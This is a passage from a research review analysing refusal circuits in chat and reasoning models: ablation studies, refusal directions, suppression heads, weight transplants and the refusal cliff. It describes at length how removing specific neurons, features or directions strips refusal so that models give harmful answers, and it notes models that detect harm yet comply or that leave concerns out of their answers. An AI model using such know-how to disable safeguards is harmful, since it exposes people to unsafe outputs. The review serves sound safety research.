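The simplest explanation is that several heads carry copies of the same signal, which add up. This fits the result in Phi-4-mini, where removing one head leaves the total high enough for a refusal, while removing 26 brings it too low on some prompts. It also fits the patching experiments in which adding a harmful signal to a harmless run had a larger effect than removing it from a harmful one.

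Researchers have often described self-repair as backup components switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components were active all along, pushing in the opposite direction. They studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the judgement. Ahmad's team set these neurons to a series of values, or doses, and measured how much each later component then contributed to the correct verdict. Within the normal range of values, the contribution was close to a straight line:

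$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the main neurons have their usual values, 0 when they carry no information about truth, and −1 when they have the values from the opposite statement. "Own" is a component's contribution without any signal from those neurons, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to them. A component with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −3 normally contributes −2, which works against the correct verdict. Without the signal, it contributes 1. In an ordinary ablation experiment, this would look like a backup switching on, although the component has followed the same rule throughout.

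The main evidence against a switch is that the components' contributions change linearly with the dose. A backup that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, and then contribute more. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion of counterweights may be different in the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

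This account also helps explain why different ways of removing a component give different results. Zeroing a component or replacing its output with an average changes that output by an amount that the experimenter hasn't chosen and that varies from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues did not test refusal. The last attention layer of Sarvam-30B and the opposing heads in Phi-4-mini might be counterweights, since they work against refusal in the intact model. To test this, researchers would have to weaken a safety head in steps and measure whether the opposition to refusal shrinks in proportion.

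The evidence for dormant features comes from work on refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a set of features whose removal would turn a refusal into a harmful answer. They found one for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing the same number of random active features worked on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

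In these sets, 1,656 of 2,538 features in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive to begin with. Removing only the active features reduced the number of successes from about 600 prompts to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an inactive feature should make no difference. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive features switch on and restore the refusal once the active ones are gone.

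The positions where the redundant features become active complicate this explanation. In Llama, 74% of them became active on template tokens after the removal, and nearly all of those fired on the marker that opens every prompt. Activations at that first position can't depend on the request, because attention reads only from the current and earlier positions. The features that fire there therefore can't be detecting harm in place of the removed ones. They may add a constant push towards refusal, or they may be reacting to the disturbance that the removal caused at that position.

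Some evidence supports a constant push in Gemma. Strengthening the features at the opening marker made the model describe meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, refuse to discuss it. Llama gave no clear refusals, although it produced some stray uses of "no".

The researchers also searched both models for additional features related to the first set. Removing only these additional features changed the outcome in 89% of the cases tested in Llama but in 3% in Gemma. In Llama, this removal also greatly weakened the original features, so the two groups seem to work partly in sequence. Features in a sequence are not redundant, because breaking the sequence at any point can stop the refusal.

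*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair to find hidden components. The method removes a known circuit, then measures which remaining components become important. It could show whether other heads take over refusal after a safety head is removed. It could not by itself distinguish a dormant component from a counterweight, since both would look more helpful after the removal. Distinguishing them would require measurements at several doses.

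### How small a sufficient set can be

Siu and colleagues reproduced most of the effect of removing a mid-network refusal direction from the residual stream by removing it only from the outputs of a selected 28–48% of earlier modules. As a check, they removed it from the outputs of all the other earlier modules instead. The last two columns give the resulting harmful answers as a percentage of those produced by removing the direction from the residual stream.

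| Model | Modules in the set | Share of earlier modules | Effect of changing the set | Effect of changing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

Here, "sufficient" means that changing these modules is enough to stop most refusals, which is closer to what other studies call "necessary." The experiment does not show that these modules could produce a refusal if the rest of the network were held at reference values.

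Refusal in Mistral and Qwen may need contributions from both the selected modules and the remaining ones, so that weakening either group can bring the total too low. This is a likelier explanation for the two models' higher figures in the last column than redundancy, which is how Siu and colleagues interpret them. If the remaining modules held a full backup copy, the models would still have refused after the selected set was changed, and they mostly did not.

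Another of their tests has a similar problem. They started with a large set of changed modules and returned one at a time to normal, and refusals hardly increased whichever one they chose. The researchers again take this as a sign of redundancy, but it shows only that no single module was enough to restore refusal.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports a far smaller set, the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Across eight chat models, switching these neurons off reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 78–93% to 2–58%. The effect was no weaker in larger models, with refusals falling from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen2.5-72B. However, 0.1% is about 130 neurons in the smaller model and about 2,400 in the larger one.

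The effect on harmful answers was probably smaller than the effect on refusals. The experiment counted refusals by searching for keywords, and this count fell by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. When a language model judged the answers, the scores for harmful compliance rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the Llama answers must have contained no refusal keywords but still been of little use to someone with a harmful request.

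The baseline figures are inconsistent too. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of requests in the main test but 43% in another comparison on the same benchmark. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to selecting the neurons with fewer prompts in the second comparison. That can't be the reason, because the baseline model has no neurons switched off.

The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, so they don't show that one study found a set hundreds of times smaller than the other. Siu's team counted whole modules, and the seven MLPs they selected in Qwen3-4B contain 19% of that model's MLP neurons. They also changed only one direction in each module's output, while Herring's team set entire neurons to zero. Siu's 28–48% is a share of the modules before a middle layer, while Herring's 0.1% is a share of the MLP neurons in the whole network, excluding attention.

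The teams also used different standards to choose their sets. Siu's team kept removing modules until removing any more would have weakened the effect too much. Herring's team fixed the size at 0.1% and accepted whatever reduction followed, so a smaller set might have worked almost as well.

Both results could be true of the same model. In the two models that Herring and colleagues examined layer by layer, the selected neurons were concentrated in the last tenth of the network, which the module search did not cover. Many early and middle modules could build up the harm signal, and a few late neurons could play a large part in turning it into a refusal.

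### Tests for a subnetwork

A loss of refusal after an ablation is weak evidence for a subnetwork unless several other explanations fail. Random components of the same number and strength should have much less effect. The model should still write coherent text, and its answers to harmless requests should stay the same. Different sets of harmful prompts should also lead to roughly the same components. The studies of sufficient sets meet these standards unevenly:

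| Study | Random control | Coherence | Harmless tasks | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Random directions, but not random modules | Harmful answers judged by a model | MMLU within 2 points | Similar sets in repeated searches on the same prompts |
| Prakash and colleagues | Random active features | Harmful answers judged by a model | Text prediction slightly worse than after removing the refusal direction | Not reported |
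| Herring and colleagues | None in the main tests | Repetition score | MMLU within 1 point | Not reported |

Researchers need to check coherence because broken text can look like either compliance or refusal. Herring's team compared their method with steering the residual stream. At full strength, steering made Qwen2.5-72B so repetitive that the keyword search counted 98% of its responses as refusals. Their repetition score detects such repetition, but it would miss a fluent answer to the wrong question.

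Tests on harmless tasks can also distinguish two interventions that reduce refusal equally well. Removing the refusal direction from every earlier module in Phi-4-mini lowered its score by 22 points on MMLU and 28 on a set of school maths problems. Removing it from the smaller set of modules lowered each score by 2 points or less. The smaller intervention was also limited to about half of the residual stream's dimensions, which may explain some of the improvement.

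The hardest test for a proposed safety region is stability, meaning that a method finds the same region when given different harmful prompts. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* tested existing methods for finding "safety regions" by running each one on ten sets of harmful prompts. The score was the number of weights or neurons found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one, so a method that always found the same region would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. After the researchers excluded weights or neurons that the same method also marked as important for ordinary requests, no score was higher than 0.37.

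These scores are higher than random selection would produce, since ten random selections of a few percent of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common. The overlap among ten sets also can't exceed the overlap between any two of them. But the results depend on the prompts. With one neuron-level method in Llama-3-8B, adding a ninth similar dataset to the comparison lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding a dataset from a different source lowered it by 23.7%.

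### Whether safety has its own subspace

If safety depended on its own subspace, meaning a set of directions in the weights, developers could protect those directions during later training. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the main directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change along those directions.

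The main directions preserved more of both the maths improvement and the harmfulness than random directions did. They seem to be directions in which any training has a large effect on behaviour. In another test, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was maths. Deleting the part of the weight change along the main directions lowered both harmfulness and maths scores, so it did not selectively remove what the model had learned from the harmful data.

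Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations. They found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from maths problems, and they conclude that safety has no distinct subspace in activations either. However, their measure compares the directions along which activations are largest, and a refusal direction need not be one of them. If harmful and harmless prompts each used 100 directions and shared 99, the overlap would be 0.99, but the remaining direction could still separate the two groups perfectly. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction. The experiments on weights are stronger evidence that safety and general ability are entangled.

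*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that raw activations are the wrong place to search for a safety subspace, because many features share the same dimensions. It proves that, under a simplified model of activations, sparse-autoencoder features can recover the subspace with arbitrarily little error, while a search of the raw activations can't reduce the error below a fixed level. The proof assumes that a set of safety features exists, which is the point in dispute.

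*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) gives an example of safety changing sharply while usefulness stays nearly the same. Its method restricts fine-tuning to weight changes that should leave the model's activations on harmful prompts undisturbed. The model fine-tuned this way had a harmfulness score of 3.6% and a task accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 52% and 28.6% without the restriction. The method works only if the new task can use some directions that harmful prompts barely use, but it doesn't require any direction to serve safety alone.

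Partial separation also appears in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025). In one modified version of Llama-2-7b-chat, the safety examples no longer formed distinct groups, but the truthfulness and emotion examples still did. A different modification distorted all three sets of groups. The evidence is a plot of only the two directions along which the activations varied most, so the safety examples may still have been separable along another direction.

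## What post-training adds to the network

Base models can already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Post-training mainly strengthens the link from that information to refusal. Researchers have studied this by comparing models before and after post-training, following one model through its checkpoints, and copying weights from aligned models into unaligned ones. They agree that post-training adds much of the push towards refusal, but agree less on which layers change most, partly because this depends on the training method.

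### Eighteen models before and after training

Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their aligned versions. Harm was about as readable from attention updates after post-training as before, and somewhat less readable from MLP updates. They measured readability by AUC, which doesn't measure the size of the harm signal, so the signal could still have grown.

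Refusal writing, the extra push that a component gives to refusal words on harmful prompts, changed far more. The MLPs' total rose in all 18 pairs and attention's in 12. The push also became less erratic and more specific to refusal words:

| Measure | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers (median) | 23% | 64% |
| Negative MLP writing relative to positive | 0.78 | 0.32 |
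| Negative attention writing relative to positive | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP writing for refusal words relative to random word lists | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention writing for refusal words relative to random word lists | 0.77 | 1.63 |

A ratio of 1.10 means that the base models' MLPs favoured refusal words hardly more than other words. They also spread their writing about evenly across the layers.

The two columns come from different inputs, however. The aligned models received their chat template and the base models did not, so some of the change could come from the template. The plain-text test by Weng and colleagues removes this difference, and the base models' results complete the comparison:

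| Model | MLP total, base | MLP total, aligned | Last-quarter share, base | Last-quarter share, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The MLP total still rose in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. The jump from 23% to 64% therefore seems to depend heavily on the chat template. An aligned model has learned that an answer starts right after the template's last token, and it may do much of its late writing only at that token. The safer conclusion is that post-training makes the MLPs write more strongly, which is also what Weng and colleagues emphasise.

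Base models differ in how much refusal they show before post-training. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B already produced a fair amount of refusal signal, mostly in late layers. Pretraining text that contains chatbot refusals could explain this, but the study did not test that.

### When the refusal direction forms

Reblitz-Richardson used the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to track how directions form during training, including a set that separates moral from neutral text. After 1,000 training steps, this set already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its state at the end of pretraining, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations, then rotated the set by about 40 degrees, reducing its cosine similarity with its pretrained state to 0.757. Later training stages barely moved it further.

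The refusal direction has no such history. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor in the base model from the same contrast between prompts and compared it with the aligned model's refusal direction. The cosine was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Whether that counts as small depends on what unrelated directions would give:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random directions, on average | 0.012 |
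| Random directions that follow the activations' spread, 95th percentile | 0.070 |
| Refusal precursor and aligned refusal direction | 0.155 |
| Moral directions before and after fine-tuning | 0.757 |

The second row is the stricter null because activations vary mostly along a limited number of dimensions, and unrelated directions tend to share them. The value of 0.155 is about twice that null, which is evidence of a real but weak precursor.

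Noise does not explain the low cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction from separate halves of the prompts, the two halves gave a reliability of 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the cosine only to 0.156. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form while its cosine with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it was not slowly turning into that direction.

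What the precursor represents is less clear. A base model does not refuse consistently, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts probably captures harm more than refusal. The harm and refusal directions differ even within an aligned model. The low cosine is good evidence that post-training builds a new refusal direction, but the base model could still contain components that can act on it.

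*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that post-training changes the refusal direction. The study tested directions from base and post-trained models in each other. The direction for whether a statement is true was similar in both models and worked in either. The refusal direction from the post-trained model could steer the base model, but the one from the base model had limited effect on the post-trained model. So the base model's later layers can already respond to the new direction, even though the base model makes little use of it.

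In a smaller model from the same developer, most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its mean-difference direction had almost no effect. After fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and its direction closely matched that of the final model. The direction changed little in later checkpoints, but ablating it had a considerably larger effect there than in the fine-tuned checkpoint.

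### Copying aligned weights into unaligned models

*Localizing Safety Alignment* transplanted weights between models in two pairs, each made up of an unaligned model and an aligned one with the same architecture. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which its developers had trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

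For each pair and each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. They copied one group of weights from the aligned model into the unaligned one, ran the hybrid on these prompts, and read every answer to count refusals. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30.

| Pair | Benchmark | All attention weights | All MLP weights | MLPs in layers 8–11 | First half of network | Second half |
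|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| RealSafe | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| RealSafe | AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison (27 to 10 at the lowest), and in two comparisons attention weights restored none. Neither kind was always enough on its own. On SGXSTest, the aligned Llama model refused all 30 prompts, but the hybrids refused at most 4. Refusing the rest must have required attention and MLP weights together, or weights that neither transplant included.

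To find the most important layers, the study divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. It tried copying each block alone, kept the best one, then tried adding each remaining block to it, and continued until it had copied them all. It broke ties by counting safe answers that were not explicit refusals. The block for layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches.

Layers 8 to 11 probably matter more than other blocks of the same size, but not by much. In the Llama pair, the winning block produced 3 refusals on 90 prompts. On SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals, so the tie-break decided the winner. The RealSafe evidence is better, since the winning block produced 20 refusals on 90 prompts and the next block produced 15. But in the larger test of 100 prompts, it led the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, by only 13 refusals to 11.

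The blocks also interact. In the 100-prompt test, the best six of the seven RealSafe blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the last block lowered that to 61. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid fell from 8 refusals with six blocks to 4 with seven. These drops are somewhat exaggerated because the search chose blocks using the same prompts on which the results were reported, but five of the six searches on the main benchmarks had at least one drop. This is not surprising, because post-training adjusted all the layers together, so a hybrid can contain a block whose adjustments depend on others that are missing.

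### How mid-depth weights can matter when the verdict comes late

Layers 8 to 11 lie in roughly the second quarter of both networks, far from the late MLPs that write most of the refusal. These findings are compatible because a writing score measures which component finally makes the refusal words more likely, while a transplant tests which weights change the outcome when replaced.

Suppose a middle block produces a signal, a late MLP multiplies it to give a push towards refusal, and the model refuses when the push exceeds 5. In the unaligned model, the signal is 1 and the multiplier is 2. Post-training raises the signal to 4 and the multiplier to 3, which increases the push from 2 to 12, so the model refuses.

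| Aligned weights copied | Signal | Multiplier | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | Answers |
| Middle block | 4 | 2 | 8 | Refuses |
| Late MLP | 1 | 3 | 3 | Answers |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 12 | Refuses |

The late MLP writes the entire push toward refusal in every row, but copying its weights has no effect without a stronger harm signal. The middle block's weights matter more because the unaligned model's late MLP can already turn a strong harm signal into a refusal.

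After post-training, the middle block could move harm information that was already present onto a direction that the late layers respond to. A probe would find the information equally well before and after the move. The new refusal direction in OLMo-3 fits this account, as does Du and colleagues' finding that a base model responds to a direction from its post-trained version.

The Llama pair supports this explanation better than the RealSafe pair. Copying the first half of the Llama network gave 30 refusals on 90 prompts, while copying the second half gave 2. In the RealSafe pair, copying the second half gave more refusals than copying the first, 38 against 29, and 44 against 24 on the set of 100 prompts. Training seems to have changed that model's later layers in ways that affect refusal, even though no single late block stands out. The difference between the pairs could come partly from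 how the models were trained. The aligned Llama model descends from an instruction-tuned version, so its weights may also reflect ordinary instruction training, while the RealSafe pair differs by safety training alone.

### Different training, different circuits

Nguyen and colleagues tested more directly how training affects the circuit by comparing three training methods: plain examples, examples with written reasons, and preferences between responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, the refusal directions from plain examples and from preferences were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from written reasons.

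The components' effects on refusal also varied with the training method. In Llama, the same layer-30 attention head opposed refusal in all three versions, with an effect of −0.33 after plain examples, −0.20 after written reasons and −0.15 after preferences. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs near the end promoted refusal after training on plain examples or preferences, but the layer-31 MLP opposed it (−0.36) after training on written reasons. In Gemma, plain examples and preferences left many components with similar positive effects, while written reasons produced a few MLPs with strong effects, some promoting refusal and others opposing it.

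Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method rather than the data. That is fairly convincing for the two versions trained on examples, which shared the same 20,000 prompts. The preference version used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its differences could come from the method or the data. The models trained on written reasons also reason before they answer, which could change when the verdict forms as well as where. Some of the component rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the rank correlation between rankings was 0.93 after training on written reasons, but only 0.45 after training on plain examples and 0.39 after training on preferences, so part of the apparent difference between the latter two versions may be noise.

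Even the wording of the refusals in the training data can affect the result. Labunets derives this from the way training adjusts a model to produce the first word of a refusal, $r$. For the last layer's activation, the adjustment points along

$$w_r - \sum_t p_t\, w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the output vector for token $t$ and $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives it. If every training refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for every prompt, and the adjustments tend to line up along one direction. More varied openings spread them out. A quantity called stable rank measures this spread. For the first words themselves, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if all refusals start alike and 8 if they are split evenly among eight openings.

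Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first words, and compared the versions once each refused about 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. This suggests that the single refusal direction found in many chat models is partly a product of repetitive training data.

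The evidence that the direction originally arose this way is weaker. Labunets measured how training steps on refusals change the activations, and found that the main direction of change had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. But the model could already refuse, so further refusal training might follow a direction that exists for some other reason.

### Reusing a located circuit

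Finding a circuit takes many runs of a model, and the result does not seem to be reusable across generations of a model family. Frank ranked the attention heads that contribute most to political refusals in three generations of Qwen models and found that any two generations shared at most two of their top 20. Over the same generations, political refusals fell from 33% to zero as the models shifted to answers that followed the Chinese government's line. The strongest head's contribution also dropped sharply in the newest generation.

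A low overlap is almost unavoidable here because developers train each generation afresh, often with a different number of layers and heads. Head 17 in layer 17 of one model has no particular relation to the head with the same number in another. Frank describes the low overlap as the circuit relocating, but the same computation could have survived under different labels. Either way, a list of heads from the old model is useless for the new one.

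In an earlier study, Frank found that political-sensitivity directions from one model also did not work in another. This too was likely, since separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. The relations between directions also varied, which is more informative. The directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were nearly perpendicular in models from three developers (a cosine of about 0.05), but almost identical in the early layers of a model from a fourth (0.93). An edit that affects only political answers in one model could therefore disrupt safety refusals in another.

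The side effects of a single method can vary just as much between models. Nguyen and colleagues steered their Llama and Gemma models towards refusal. Even modest steering cut the score of the Llama version trained on plain examples from 35.5% to 16.5% on general-knowledge questions, while the Gemma models' scores barely changed.

Reuse is more plausible between checkpoints of one model, since the refusal direction in OLMo-2 changed little after supervised fine-tuning. But the effect of ablating it grew, so researchers would have to measure the direction's influence again after each training stage. For a new model generation, or a model trained to refuse by another method, they would have to search for the circuit again. The search methods still apply, but a monitor or edit built on particular heads may stop working without any visible change in the model's refusals.

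## Where the pathway fails: reasoning, over-refusal and missed harm

If refusal happens in two stages, a model can fail in three ways. It can miss the harm in a request, detect the harm but not refuse, or refuse a harmless request. Researchers can partly distinguish these failures by taking measurements inside the network. In reasoning models, these measurements change greatly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, although the outcome is often predictable much earlier. Researchers have mostly tested such diagnoses on familiar kinds of prompt and on open models with at most about 32 billion parameters.

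### Missed harm and unused harm signals

Refusal rates don't show whether a model fails to recognize harm or recognizes it but doesn't act on it, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these problems need opposite remedies. If the model represents harm poorly, it needs more or better safety training data. If it represents harm well but doesn't use the information, developers have to repair the later step, for instance by strengthening components as *From Detection to Refusal* did. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tried to distinguish the two problems with a probe carried over from another setting, but withdrew the result because the researchers did not trust the probe.

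Some failures do look like unused harm signals. The language gap in Sarvam-30B is a partial example. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) give another from medicine in *What the model knows but does not say*. They applied a verbaliser, a model that turns activations into plain-language descriptions, to Gemma-3-27B. A second model, which never saw the request, then judged whether each description expressed concern about safety. For unsafe clinical requests, the concern appeared while Gemma was still processing the prompt, yet Gemma complied with 6 of the 20 requests. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser may draw on its own learned knowledge rather than the activations.

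A model's written reasoning can include a concern that its answer omits. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to leave a concern about values out of its answers. It complied in all 100 cases, but the concern appeared in its reasoning in 83 of them. Some of these mentions may only have restated the instruction.

### Refusal writing waits for the answer

Weng and colleagues followed both stages through the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each stage at the start of the model's turn, at the start of the reasoning, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through it, and just before the first visible word of the answer.

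Harm was readable at every position, but less so inside the reasoning than at either end. Weng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning tokens carry a lot of task content, which dilutes the harm signal. The choice of positions may also contribute, because the word halfway through the reasoning differs between prompts, which adds variation unrelated to harm, whereas the answer always starts with the same template token.

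Refusal writing followed a different pattern. The MLPs' extra push towards refusal words on harmful prompts was weak at all three positions inside the reasoning and did not build up from one to the next, but it jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. In Qwen3-8B, it was at most 1.7 inside the reasoning and 18.7 before the answer. Attention showed no comparable rise. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the MLP median just before the answer was still 13.9, so strong refusal writing there does not depend on the model reasoning first.

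The timing partly reflects what the score measures, since words such as "sorry" and "sure" are unlikely in the middle of a chain of reasoning. A model could therefore commit to a refusal early and show almost no refusal writing until it began its answer.

### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* examined reasoning models that often give harmful answers. The study trained a linear probe on last-layer activations at the final token before the answer. The positive examples were harmful AdvBench prompts that the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless prompts with ordinary answers from the conversation dataset UltraChat. With 256 training examples, the probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. The study then computed the probe's output, which it calls the refusal score, at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

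On harmful prompts, the score in the poorly aligned models rose gradually and then levelled off at about the same value as in better-aligned models from the same families. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed template that closes the reasoning. This drop, called the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers and small or absent in the better-aligned Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made a model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

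To find the cause, the study isolated what each attention head added to the residual stream at the cliff and gave that vector alone to the probe:

$$s_h = w \cdot \Delta_h + b$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of head $h$, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset. A low score means the head pushes against refusal. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and the study named them refusal suppression heads. Like the logit lens, this method assumes that earlier layers represent refusal in the same way as the last layer.

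The study then scaled the suppression heads' output to zero and adjusted the remaining output to keep its overall size stable. Before any changes, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31–32% of JailbreakBench prompts and 19–38% of prompts from WildJailbreak, another benchmark. Removing 3% of the heads brought the rate below 10%. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the study did not test full answers at that setting because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

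These results support the claim that some heads suppress refusal, but they don't show that the heads do so selectively. A general shift towards refusal would also have reduced the number of harmful answers. The study doesn't report how often the edited models refused harmless requests, or the effect of removing random heads.

Other work has found components that oppose refusal, including a group of attention heads in Phi-4-mini and the last attention layer of Sarvam-30B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that heads involved in selecting an answer in Llama-3.1-8B can suppress refusal, and that ablating them partly restores it.

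The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. They scored each example by the height of the plateau minus the final refusal score, then fine-tuned the two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful answers fell to 3–5% on JailbreakBench and 6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 1–2.5% after training on the full set. Training on the smaller set lowered scores on one general-knowledge test by about 1 point, compared with 2 or more with the full set. The main results don't include a comparison with 700 random examples, so the benefit of selecting by the cliff is uncertain.

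### Whether the accounts agree

The timeline and the cliff study both find a large change where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Their results seem to conflict before that point, because the refusal score is high during much of the reasoning while refusal writing is almost absent.

The probe's training examples can explain the difference. Every positive example was harmful and refused, and every negative one was harmless and answered, so the refusal score may largely measure harm. The plateau would then be the harm signal that Weng and colleagues also found during reasoning, and the cliff would show a model failing to turn that signal into a refusal. To test this, researchers could train the probe on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They would also need to check its accuracy during reasoning, because the cliff study trained it only on the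 final token.

The dip in readability doesn't contradict the plateau either. AUC falls when the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more, which can happen even if the average score on harmful prompts stays high. The studies found opposite changes at the end of the reasoning mainly because they concentrated on different models. The Qwen3 models usually write a refusal at that point, while the models with a cliff often don't.

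A third study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that whether a model will refuse is still undecided when its reasoning ends. It tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on difficult harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that tend to cause refusals. A linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95, even when the comparison included only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the probe can't have been detecting only the difference between the two sets. The word at that position was a much poorer predictor than the activation.

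Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the two outcomes were at each point $t$ in the reasoning:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ is the average activation in runs that ended in refusal, $\mu_C$ is the average in runs that ended in compliance, and $V$ is the total variation within the two groups. $J$ was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Some of the dip may again come from the greater variety of words inside the reasoning, which increases $V$.

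The same pattern appeared in five more models, including one from the cliff study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In that model, runs that ended in refusal already differed from those that ended in compliance at the first reasoning token, long before the cliff.

Later reasoning seldom seemed to change the outcome. The researchers cut reasoning traces off at different lengths, sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace, and computed

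$$4q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of refusals. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. On average it was below 0.2 with only the first fifth of the reasoning. This shows that answers from the same shortened trace tend to agree, but the complete trace could still lead consistently to a different answer.

Switching reasoning off altogether is a more direct test. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, and no model did better on both harmful and harmless prompts with reasoning on. In three of the four models, reasoning led to more compliance overall, which fits the cliff study's finding that models refused more when their reasoning was cut short. The text of the reasoning could also be misleading. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had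 no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

A refusal can be predictable from the start and still depend on the reasoning that follows. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B depends partly on the reasoning text itself.

### Perception and decision scores

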